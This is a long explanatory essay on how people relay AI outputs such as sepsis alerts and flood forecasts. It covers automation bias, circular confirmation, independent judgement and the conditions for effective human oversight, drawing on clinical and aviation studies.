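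Even so, one doctor described every call as "completely disruptive to workflow", and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Doctors also said they were more likely to ignore pop-ups, and that a human voice got their attention immediately. One compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers the information and calls it out to the right people.

The relay also took time. A nurse might wait an hour or two to reach a doctor who was resuscitating someone. Nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they called, although the model was already useful within the first hour after a patient arrived. Their caution was reasonable given that four out of five red cards were wrong, but it shortened the early warning the system was meant to provide.

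Nurses found it harder to explain the score. They had to tell doctors that a patient with stable vital signs was at high risk, but couldn't say why. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Duke nurse Dina Sarro recalled in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Nurses who disagreed with a doctor were in a weak position to object. One told Sandhu and colleagues that she didn't argue if doctors weren't worried about sepsis, because they knew the patient and she was looking at a screen. Another said it would be hard to press doctors who didn't know her to give antibiotics, and that it might be different if she were in the department with them.

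Nurses also reported hearing from some doctors that they had feared lawsuits when the calls began. If a doctor decided not to treat a patient after a warning and the patient then developed sepsis, the warning could be used against the doctor. None of the doctors quoted in the study mentions this fear. Working relations improved over time. The team also stopped requiring a call when a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

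In another change, the Sepsis Watch nurse began calling the bedside nurse directly when a patient was waiting for a treatment that a doctor had already ordered. At first, the Sepsis Watch nurse had called a charge nurse, who managed intake for the department and was expected to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that direct calls worked better.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, a sociologist, call much of what the nurses did "repair work". Sepsis Watch had disrupted the usual relations between nurses and doctors, and the nurses repaired them with tact, timing and patience. According to Data & Society, which published their report, this work is often hidden and undervalued. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which relays a report by STAT News, adds that the work was emotionally difficult and took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

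Such work can stay hidden, as it did in the weekly reports to the hospital's oversight committee. These covered the number of new patients on the app, how long patients waited on its first list and how many received each treatment on time. The listed measures did not include how many calls the nurses made, how many went unanswered or how often a doctor disagreed. A manager who saw only these figures could reasonably conclude that the app was doing the work, and might cut the nurses' hours to save money.

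### Circular confirmation

One emergency doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that when he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection in the blood, he could "pretty much bet you money" that he would get a call from Sepsis Watch sixty minutes later saying the patient had tested positive for risk. He concluded that the model gave blood cultures a lot of weight.

His explanation is plausible. The designers had deliberately included treatments and tests that clinicians order when they suspect sepsis, because this made the predictions more accurate. Their examples are antibiotics and lactate tests, so these do not confirm his theory about blood cultures. But if he was right, the call was circular confirmation, because the model's prediction reflected his own suspicion from the record and the nurse relayed it to him as what looked like independent evidence.

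The damage is easiest to see with numbers. After examining a patient, suppose the doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds he should hold after an alert:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{sepsis}, K)}{P(\text{alert} \mid \text{no sepsis}, K)}$$

Here $K$ is everything the doctor already knows, including what he has ordered. If the alert is four times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, the new odds are 1 to 1, and the chance of sepsis rises from 20 to 50 per cent. But if the model raises an alert whenever someone orders blood cultures, the alert is equally likely with or without sepsis, so the fraction is 1 and the chance should stay at 20 per cent. A doctor who mistakes the second kind of alert for the first becomes much more confident for no reason. If he then orders antibiotics,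 the order goes into the record too, and the next score may rise again.

Real alerts will mostly fall between these extremes, because the model also uses vital signs and test results that the doctor may not have seen. The same alert can also be more useful to a doctor who has just come on shift, who may learn from it that a colleague was worried about infection. A call with no new information can still be a useful prompt. The doctor who complained about the blood cultures admitted that he had been thinking about infection but hadn't been worried enough to start full treatment for sepsis.

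The nurse couldn't see the model's reasons, but she could see in the chart when the doctor had ordered the cultures. "The score went up after you ordered cultures, and I can't see any other change" is a more honest message than "she's come up as high risk". If the patient's blood pressure had also fallen, the nurse should have said that first.

### COMPOSER and its successor

At the University of California San Diego, the bedside nurse was the intermediary between COMPOSER, another deep learning model, and the doctor. When an emergency nurse opened a patient's chart, the system showed her any alert and the main factors behind it. She could respond that she suspected no infection, that treatment or tests were already in progress, or that she would notify the doctor immediately.

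The nurse's answer also blocked further alerts for that patient, although it gave the model no information about the patient's condition. The block lasted 8 hours if she suspected no infection and 12 hours after either of the other answers. If she clicked "will notify" and was then called to another emergency, her click could stop alerts for that patient for 12 hours before any doctor had heard from her.

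Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared outcomes in two emergency departments before and after the COMPOSER system went live in December 2022. They studied 6,217 patients with sepsis over the 705 days before the launch and the 145 days after it. Hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5 per cent. A statistical model that allowed for earlier trends, season and patients' health projected 11.4 per cent without COMPOSER (95 per cent interval 9.8 to 13.0). The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 lives over five months. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatment rose to 53.4 per cent, against a projected 48.4 per cent.

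This is encouraging, but much of the effect on mortality depends on the projection. The rate before the launch was 10.3 per cent, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The remaining 1.1 points come from the estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. That estimate is reasonable for a period that ran mostly through winter, but it is hard to verify without a comparison hospital. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites.

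The study's definition of sepsis could also make mortality fall without any lives being saved. To count as septic, a patient needed a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. An alert that leads doctors to test and treat more people can therefore add patients to the count, and if those patients are less ill, the mortality rate falls. The number of septic patients rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, though winter could explain that. Patients' severity scores were similar in both periods, which is some evidence against the idea that the added patients were less ill.

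The study's evidence about the relay itself is weaker. Nurses answered about 55 per cent of alerts with "will notify MD immediately", and these patients received antibiotics sooner than those whose nurses closed the chart without answering. However, patients whose nurses answered that treatment was already in progress received them sooner by almost the same amount. Nurses may have chosen these two answers for the patients who looked most ill. The first answer also records only what the nurse meant to do, so the study cannot show how often a conversation followed or what the doctor said.

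*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, describes another AI tool that seemed to reduce deaths in a before-and-after comparison. When the researchers added a control group, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The evidence that alerts can speed up treatment is better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. The study tested the flag and the message together, so it doesn't show how much the message contributed.

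The choice of who receives an alert is understudied. Duke sent its alerts to a remote specialist with time to read the chart, while San Diego sent its own to a nurse who could look at the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, found that the literature deals inconsistently with who receives an alert and when they should escalate it.

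San Diego began running a successor, COMPOSER-LLM, in May 2024. It still alerts nurses, but when the original score is uncertain, a language model also reads the clinical notes. For these patients, an alert goes out only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses and the language model identifies a suspected bacterial infection. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, tested the system on 754 emergency visits. The share of alerts that were correct rose from 25 to 58 per cent, and the system still caught about 71 per cent of sepsis cases.

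Fewer false alarms would make a nurse's calls much more credible. But in uncertain cases the alert now depends partly on what clinicians have already written, which makes circular confirmation more likely. A nurse who relays one of these alerts should check whether the suspicion came from the doctor she is about to call.

### A sepsis alert that became an order

Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse followed the protocol and told Hart to take the woman to a room, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

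Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing. He warned that the usual amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's own account. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, and that it viewed AI as a tool that supports but does not supersede its staff's judgement. The danger Hart describes is also his assessment, since the woman never received the fluids.

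If the account is accurate, the message became more forceful at each step without anyone needing to exaggerate. The system flagged a risk, the protocol prescribed a standard response, and the charge nurse ordered that response for this patient. By the time the order reached the bedside, Hart's observation about the catheter looked like disobedience, when it was the sort of information that should have been passed back to the system.

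He could raise his objection only with the person he was contradicting, and it reached a doctor because one happened to be nearby. The order for dopamine would treat this patient but would not correct the system. Unless somebody also reported the problem, the next patient with a dialysis catheter could set off the same alert and the same order for fluids.

Policies can require staff to respond to relayed alerts even when they don't trust them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to assess each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser Permanente said that its care teams still made the decisions and that it continuously tested and monitored the tools.

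### How wording changes along the way

Published research on these systems contains several small examples of claims that people stated with more certainty as they passed them on. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues reported how Duke's hospital had performed before the launch of Sepsis Watch and left the system's effects for later evaluation. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review article, cites the same figures as evidence of improvement, although it notes that they predate the launch.

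| Original information | Later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before Sepsis Watch, 62 per cent of Duke's sepsis patients received antibiotics within three hours | The review says that introducing the system "led to improvements" and cites this figure | A starting point became a result |
| San Diego nurses clicked that they would notify a doctor for about 55 per cent of alerts | Boussina and colleagues write in their discussion that nurses "transmitted" these alerts to doctors | An intention became an action |
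| Two clinicians agreed that 31 of 50 patients with false alarms from COMPOSER-LLM had a suspicion of bacterial infection | The abstract by Shashikumar and colleagues says these patients "had bacterial infections" | A suspicion became a diagnosis |

The later versions are shorter and easier to remember than the originals, and such changes can arise without dishonesty. The missing words are "before", "will" and "suspicion of". The writers who made these changes had time to revise their work. A nurse on the telephone or a crew on the radio has much less time, and the person at the other end usually can't check what they heard against an original.

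Each person added to the relay may drop these words, which is a good reason to copy Duke and let the person with the information speak directly to the person who needs it. Where that isn't possible, the intermediary can pass on the original wording along with her summary.

### A procedure for relaying reports

Good relaying starts with separating what someone saw from what they inferred. "There's water coming up through two drains" is an observation, while "the river is backing up" is an explanation that may be wrong. This is especially important when someone will enter the report as data, because the system may have no way to record that part of it was a guess.

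The intermediary should also name the source and the time. If the source is a person, the recipient may want to call them back. If the source is a system, the intermediary should say what changed just before the alert and whether any of it came from the recipient. The planning officer's message about the drains might look like this:

> **To the forecasting desk, 21:04**
>
> At 21:00, crew 3 saw water coming up through two drains in Mill Lane, west of the railway. It is ankle-deep. They think the river is backing up through the drains, but they haven't lifted a cover to check. Your latest map shows this street as dry. Please tell me by 21:20 whether you are changing the drainage data.

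The person at the desk then reads the message back, as a pilot does with instructions from air traffic control. If he replies that the west side is flooding, the officer can correct him and say that the report is about two drains in one street. He should also say what he will do with the report. "I'll mention it to the modeller" means that a person will know, while "I've changed the drainage data for the 22:00 run" means that the next map may differ. The officer can pass his answer on to the crew, who otherwise won't know whether it was worth calling.

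People need a way to raise objections that does not pass through the person they are contradicting. Duke's nurses could report problems with Sepsis Watch through a short survey on the tablet, by email or in regular meetings, and a committee approved the changes. This process worked for improving the app, but it is far too slow when a patient is about to receive the wrong treatment. Before each shift, an organisation should choose someone to handle urgent objections and give that person the authority to pause an order. In a hospital, this could be the doctor treating the patient. In the flood team, crews could call the commander directly if the planning officer refused to pass on a report.

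This route is for cases where following the instruction could do serious harm before the normal reply arrives. Field staff shouldn't have to use it for every disagreement, or the person at the other end will soon stop answering. Whoever takes the call should record the instruction, the objection and what happened next, and send a copy to the people who run the system. In Hart's case, they would have learned from that record that the protocol needed to check for dialysis before recommending fluids.

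## Keeping the intermediary's judgement independent

Adam Hart could object to the order for fluids because he had seen the dialysis catheter himself. A nurse who knew only about the alert would have had no grounds to object. Similarly, if everything the planning officer knows about tonight's flood comes from the flood map, her brief will repeat the map's errors in her own words, and her name on it will make it look as though she had checked them.

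The idea of tight coupling comes from the study of organisations. In 1976, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick described schools as "loosely coupled" because their parts respond to each other but stay somewhat separate. He suggested that loose coupling may give an organisation a better picture of its surroundings, since many parts observe them independently. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called a system tightly coupled when it has no slack between its parts, so that a fault in one quickly spreads to the next. An officer who depends entirely on the flood model no longer assesses the flood independently, and she passes the model's mistakes to the commander without delay.

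### Signs of tight coupling

The most basic sign that an intermediary lacks independent judgement is that she relies on the same evidence as the model. If the officer and the model both use the same drainage data, an error in it will make both of them wrong, so the commander learns very little from her agreement. The overlap can be hard to see, as it was for the Duke doctor who suspected that his own test orders were raising the sepsis score. A manager can look for it by marking each fact in the officer's last ten briefs that came from neither the model nor its data. If there are hardly any such facts, she is mostly rewording the model's map.

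The order in which the intermediary sees things also matters. Someone who has just seen a dark blue map reads a gauge slightly above normal as the start of a flood rather than an ordinary wet evening. An obvious warning sign is that she has no written estimate from before the model's run. If she starts writing estimates beforehand and they are much further from the model's figures than her old ones were, the map was probably influencing her old estimates.

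Pace is easier to measure. Suppose her brief is due twenty minutes after each hourly run. That may be long enough to summarise the map but not to find out why a gauge reading differs from it. If her briefs go out equally fast on nights when the gauges and the map conflict, she probably isn't resolving the conflict.

Skill fades more slowly, and often nobody notices until the system fails. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) reported a study indicating that pilots who rely too much on automation can lose the critical thinking they need in unexpected situations. For the planning officer, the sign would be that she makes worse plans in exercises without the model than she did a year ago.

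Her status and career can also depend on the system. If she was promoted because she is good with the flood model, pointing out its faults may feel like arguing against her own job. One sign of this is complaining about the model to colleagues but never reporting a fault in writing. Another is an appraisal that counts the briefs she produced from the model but not the errors she found. However, a manager shouldn't assume that a person with this kind of status follows the system. The Dutch intelligence officers kept their standing as interpreters of CAS after they had largely stopped using it.

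None of these signs is proof. An officer who agrees with the model every time may have checked it every time and found it right, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence unless somebody knows how she reached her view.

### Whether a second crew member helps

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

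Much of the basic evidence comes from 1990s aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and displayed the correct response. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

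The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and only one student followed none of them.

In Skitka's next experiment, people working in pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. She had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

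If the two students had checked separately and either could have stopped an error, pairs should have followed about half as many wrong instructions as individuals. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size, although it could have missed a smaller one. The co-pilot probably didn't provide an independent check, because both students watched the same screen at the same time and saw the aid's instruction before they had formed their own view. The co-pilot also had other work to do, as most real colleagues do.

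Skitka tested some simple remedies in the same experiment. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 for those with the normal training. The extra training didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed.

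Even that partial success may not carry over to professionals. *Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) found that automation bias persisted in professional aircrews, and that neither the training nor the prompts had any effect. The best predictors of pilots' performance were their performance on a control flight and the importance of the event, so crews may at least be more alert when a lot is at stake.

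Some of the crews also had what Mosier calls a "phantom memory" of a false engine fire. In an earlier study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers similarly found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. This is a serious problem for anyone who reviews an intermediary's work afterwards. The planning officer may sincerely say in the morning that the gauges supported the map, when she never looked at them or they showed something else.

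In the same study, instructions that made pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make pilots check, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### The case for close coupling

An organisation that reacted to these results by keeping its officers away from the model would lose accuracy. Skitka's students responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events with the aid and 84 without it, because the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

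Long use can also teach a person where a system fails. The correlations in Skitka's table for her first experiment imply that students who thought the aid failed more often tended to make fewer errors, although she describes the opposite relationship in the text. The figures come from only 39 students, but the result makes sense because a person who expects errors has a reason to look for them.

Teams also coordinate faster when their members know what to expect from each other, but they can become too predictable. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments on this. A navigator, a pilot and a photographer used text chat to coordinate photographing targets from a simulated drone. The navigator sent the route, the pilot and photographer agreed on height and speed, and the photographer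 reported whether the picture was good.

In the first experiment, the pilot in all 20 teams was an ordinary participant, but in half of the teams the other two members believed the pilot was a computer program. These teams planned less and were less efficient at the targets, although they liked the pilot more and found the work easier. Their messages also followed a more repetitive pattern.

In the second experiment, ten teams had a real program as the pilot, ten had an untrained person, and ten had an experimenter who used a script to ask for information and pass it on at the right moment. The program could fly the drone and exchange simple messages, but it misinterpreted ambiguous messages and was poor at anticipating its teammates' needs.

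Demir and colleagues measured how much each team's pattern of messages repeated, from 0 per cent (not at all) to 100 per cent (perfectly). In three example teams, the figure was 52 per cent with the synthetic pilot, 47 per cent with the experimenter and 34 per cent with the untrained pilot. They call these patterns rigid, metastable and unstable, respectively. A metastable team has a settled way of working but can leave it when something unexpected happens. The experimenter's teams performed best and overcame the most unexpected problems. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, which draws on the same kind of teams, also found that those with the synthetic pilot reorganised themselves less.

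Because the synthetic pilot rarely volunteered information, its human teammates also came to rely on asking for what they needed instead of offering what others would need. A flood team could fall into the same habit by waiting for each hourly map and discussing only what was on it. One remedy, suggested by the experimenter's script, is for the planning officer to ask the crews at set times what they can see that the map doesn't show.

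Modern language models converse far better than that program did, but fluent conversation may not be enough. The "computer" in the first experiment was a person who could write ordinary English, and the teams still became more rigid. But all the participants were students, and the pilot was a teammate who flew the aircraft, so these results are better evidence about the pace of work than about how people judge a forecast.

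In the third experiment, twenty teams flew ten missions with an experimenter who imitated the limited program. The teams performed better with practice. Their members offered each other more information and became better at overcoming display failures, but worse at overcoming failures in which the pilot misunderstood or failed to anticipate something. The teams also did poorly in a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a dangerous site and claimed to be doing something else.

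Experience seems to have helped teams with visible faults, but much less with a teammate whose account was wrong. The attack happened only once, near the end of the hardest mission, so the teams had no chance to learn from it. Still, a planning officer who has worked through forty storms may have learned a lot about obviously strange maps but very little about wrong maps that look normal.

### Combining judgements formed separately

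Another approach is to keep the human and AI judgements apart until both are complete. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. One person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, the organisation accepts the answer. If they disagree, a second person decides between them, also without the AI's advice.

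They compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person receives the AI's advice and makes the final decision. Their ten datasets contained more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The hybrid tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled improvement was 4.45 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.73 to 5.27.

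The reason lies in what happened when the person and the AI disagreed:

| When the AI disagreed with the first person | Person who received the AI's advice | Second person in the hybrid tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose the AI's answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly stuck to their own answers, whether or not the AI was right. The second person in the hybrid tree had no earlier answer to defend and was much more willing to side with the AI. This helped on balance because the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases.

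For oversight, though, the bottom row of the table is a worry. Suppose each person working alone is right with probability $h$, the AI is right with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The accuracy of the hybrid tree is then:

$$ha + h^2(1-a) + h(1-h)a$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right. If $h$ is 70 per cent and $a$ is 77 per cent, the result is about 81 per cent, better than either the person or the AI alone.

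But when the AI is wrong, only the second term can produce the right answer, and only if both people are right. The probability of that is $h^2$, or 49 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for one person who never saw the AI's answer. In the data, the hybrid tree was about 12 percentage points less accurate than advised people when the AI was wrong. So the procedure can raise average accuracy while lowering the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a check detects.

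Whether average accuracy matters more than avoiding rare, serious errors depends on the decision. A clinic that sorts thousands of skin images may reasonably prefer higher average accuracy, while a flood commander may care most about the one night when the map is badly wrong. She could keep the officer's and the model's judgements separate and, when they disagree, send someone to look at the river instead of settling it by a vote. That would take longer, but it could bring in evidence that neither the officer nor the model had.

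The same mathematics shows how well an officer must judge the model's advice to match the hybrid tree's 81 per cent. If she is right 70 per cent of the time unaided and rejects 80 per cent of the model's wrong answers when it disagrees with her, she must accept about 63 per cent of its correct answers when it disagrees with her. People in the ten datasets accepted only 34 per cent. If years of using the model during storms have taught her to tell good forecasts from bad ones that well, she may do better with its advice than a separate vote would.

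Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining judgements that people had already made, so the results do not show how the procedure would work in a busy organisation. The decisions were also simple choices between two answers, unlike an evacuation plan. To achieve the extra accuracy, the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases.

Keeping judgements separate also requires people who are good at the task. The hybrid tree did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons, all on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time at that task, little better than guessing. An organisation that lets its officers' unaided skill fade will therefore get less from keeping their judgements separate.

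### When several AI systems agree

An intermediary may also seek a second opinion from another AI system. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people respond to such advice. In their first study, 260 people predicted someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a person would want a second date. Each participant gave an answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final one. Every AI was right exactly 70 per cent of the time.

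Advice from three AIs rather than one raised people's final accuracy from about 71 to 74 per cent for income and from 64 to 68 per cent for dating, with no significant change for reoffending. Five AIs gave no further improvement. When the five split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before it.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect. The figures below are for people who were initially right and then saw three AIs, most of which were wrong.

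| Prediction | Kept the right answer against all three AIs | Kept it when one AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people were far more likely to keep a correct answer when a single AI dissented. The study did not control which cases produced agreement, so some of the difference may come from the cases themselves. Following a unanimous panel is often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they all agreed. But they had all learned from the same 500 training cases for each task, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three people with separate sources would have been.

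The planning officer could easily make this mistake with a language model. If she gives it the flood map and asks whether the forecast looks reasonable, she learns almost nothing new about the drains from a "yes". Before writing "two systems agree" in a brief, she should find out what data they share. If they disagree, she should tell the commander.

### How far these findings apply to a chain of people

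In almost all of these experiments, the person who made the final decision had seen the system's output, but the flood commander hasn't. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked how often research on human-AI teams mixes up such arrangements. Of the 86 papers they read in full, 27 were about one person with one AI, and 23 were about teams of several people working as peers. Fourteen of the 27 one-person papers still used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes.

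One example from Shi and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues also used, is a study of endoscopists who watched videos with and without AI support. It is good evidence about how a doctor uses advice from an AI, but it doesn't show how doctors work together or what happens when one tells another what the AI found. For that, Shi and colleagues point to a study of simulated intensive care teams, in which doctors and nurses worked with each other as well as with an AI.

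Only 20 of the 86 papers selected by Shi and colleagues specified who could see the AI's output. Judging an intermediary's work requires this detail, because a chain exists only when some people see the output and others don't. Shi and colleagues chose papers to cover a wide range of arrangements, so the numbers don't describe the whole field. The arrangements were also difficult to classify, and two coders who read the same papers agreed in only 9 of 16 cases.

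The findings on automation bias probably apply fairly well to the planning officer, who reads a system's output and has to decide whether to believe it, as Skitka's students did. Applying them to the commander is much more speculative. The commander may be less influenced by a detailed map, but unlike the students, she has no gauges to check and cannot see what the officer ignored. Skitka's experiment with pairs does not resolve this, because both students in each pair watched the same screen. A better test would give some commanders a brief based on a wrong map and others the map itself, and count how many in each group noticed the problem.

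### Recording a judgement first

The easiest remedy is for the intermediary to write down her own estimate before she sees the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that in 20 of them people decided in steps, usually giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. But most of these studies used the first answer to measure how people rely on AI, not to test whether recording it makes them more independent.

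Recording an answer first may not be enough to keep a person's judgement independent. Every participant in Tsuchiya and Baba's study had done so, but most of those who started out right still abandoned their answer when three AIs unanimously contradicted them. Berger and colleagues found the opposite problem, with people holding on to their own recorded answers too often.

Recording an estimate before seeing the model's is still useful because it lets other people see the disagreement. The planning officer could send the forecasting desk a short message at 17:45, before the six o'clock run: "I think about 20 per cent. The gauges have risen 10 centimetres in an hour and the ground is wet." If the map then shows 70 per cent, her brief can include both numbers and explain why she changed her mind. The commander will see that her first estimate differed from the model's, even if she now agrees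 with it.

After a winter of such messages, the organisation can count how often she moved towards the model when it was right and how often when it was wrong, which it can't do from her final briefs alone. The message takes a few minutes, a delay that matters little before a scheduled run but a lot when the streets are already flooding. She has to send it before she sees the model's output, because an estimate written afterwards would make her look independent when she isn't.

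Other methods for improving how people rely on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies they reviewed tested novices, so an organisation with experienced staff should try a method on its own cases before making it compulsory.

### Adding evidence, rotating staff and practising

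Adding a second source of evidence directly addresses the problem of shared evidence. For the flood team, this could mean river gauges that the model doesn't use, or a crew member who checks the embankment every hour. This requires equipment and staff time. But Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid and still followed more than half of its wrong instructions. Buying gauges won't help if the officer looks at them only after the map, or only when she already has doubts. It is better for her to include a gauge reading in the estimate she writes before the run.

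The case for rotation is weaker. A new officer has less status invested in the model and may ask questions that the old one stopped asking. But she won't know that the model runs late on small streams, and she may trust it more as a result. None of the experiments here tested rotation, though Berger and colleagues give some reason for caution about replacing experts with beginners. Compared with getting AI advice, people in the hybrid tree did up to 17 percentage points better if the second person was a high performer, but slightly worse if the second person was a low performer.

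An organisation that wants to rotate its officers could send each of them out with the crews for one shift in five. The officer would keep her knowledge of the model and gain evidence that doesn't come from it. Having two officers take turns at the same screen changes who is watching without adding new evidence.

Practising without the system protects the skill that independent judgement depends on. It is safest to practise on old events. An officer can plan for a storm from five years ago using only the gauge readings and weather reports available then, and compare her plan with what happened. Twenty storms would take her several days and still give only a rough measure of her ability. Practising on live storms would be more realistic, but it could leave residents with a worse plan, so the commander would need another officer to use the model as usual.

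The hybrid tree makes this practice part of ordinary work, because the first person judges every case unaided. Berger and colleagues suggest that this may protect people's thinking from too much AI influence, though they didn't measure skill over time.

### Controlling who sees what

Forensic laboratories have dealt with a similar problem by separating the person who knows the case from the person who examines the evidence. An examiner who knows that the police have a suspect may read an unclear DNA sample as a match. *Sequential Unmasking* proposes that a case manager who knows the background decide what to test and how. The analyst doesn't receive information that is irrelevant to the test, and interprets the sample from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's profile. This is possible because laboratories already interpret samples in cases with no suspect and later find a match in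 a database.

Deciding what to hold back is the difficult part. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, a US research centre on forensic evidence, offers laboratories a worksheet for this because they previously had little concrete guidance. Analysts use it to consider how strongly a piece of information could bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is to the task. CSAFE recommends using these criteria to decide what the examiner sees and in what order.

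In the flood team, someone at the forecasting desk could act as the case manager. The gauge readings are relevant and fairly objective, so the planning officer would get them first. The map is also relevant but could easily sway her, so the desk would release it after she had sent her estimate. If the commander has already said that she wants everyone out by midnight, the officer shouldn't hear that before judging the chance of a flood, because it doesn't affect how high the river will rise.

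Withholding information can work for only part of the officer's job. A DNA analyst can answer a narrow question without knowing much about the case, but the officer can't write a useful plan without knowing about the care home. The team would have to ask her to estimate the risk before she sees the map, and then to write the plan with all the information she can get.

This arrangement needs another capable person on every shift, and that person's mistakes are hard to detect. If the forecasting desk wrongly withholds a crew's report as irrelevant to the estimate, the officer can't challenge the decision because she doesn't know the report exists. The desk should therefore list everything it withholds and give her the list, with the map, as soon as she has sent her estimate.

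## Giving the decision-maker enough to check

An officer's independent view helps the commander only if she gets it in a form she can question. If the plan depends on a bad forecast, the brief has to give her some reason to be suspicious while there is still time to change the plan.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They count an overseer as effective only if the person meets four conditions, which together allow them to reduce risk reliably. The overseer needs causal power (some available action would prevent the harm), epistemic access (they know that the harm is coming and which action would prevent it), self-control (they are able to carry out that action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). Each condition can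 be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job.

The commander seems to have causal power, because the crews evacuate nobody without her approval. But Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one. If a brief contains a single plan and arrives ten minutes before the last safe moment to start, the commander's power to refuse is somewhere between a real option and a pseudo-option, since refusing would leave her with no plan. A second workable plan would make refusal much more realistic. She also needs some power over the forecast. If the forecasting desk can ignore her request for a new run, the next brief will contain the same error.

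Epistemic access is the hardest condition to meet for someone who sees only the brief. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a 2025 seminar on human oversight, divides it into whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. A brief that reads only "Flooding likely east of the railway" doesn't give the commander the information she needs to check it. She could easily overlook a gauge reading that contradicts the map if it is in the ninth line of a page she reads on her phone. She can't interpret "Mill Lane gauge at 1.1 metres" unless she knows that the street floods at 1.5.

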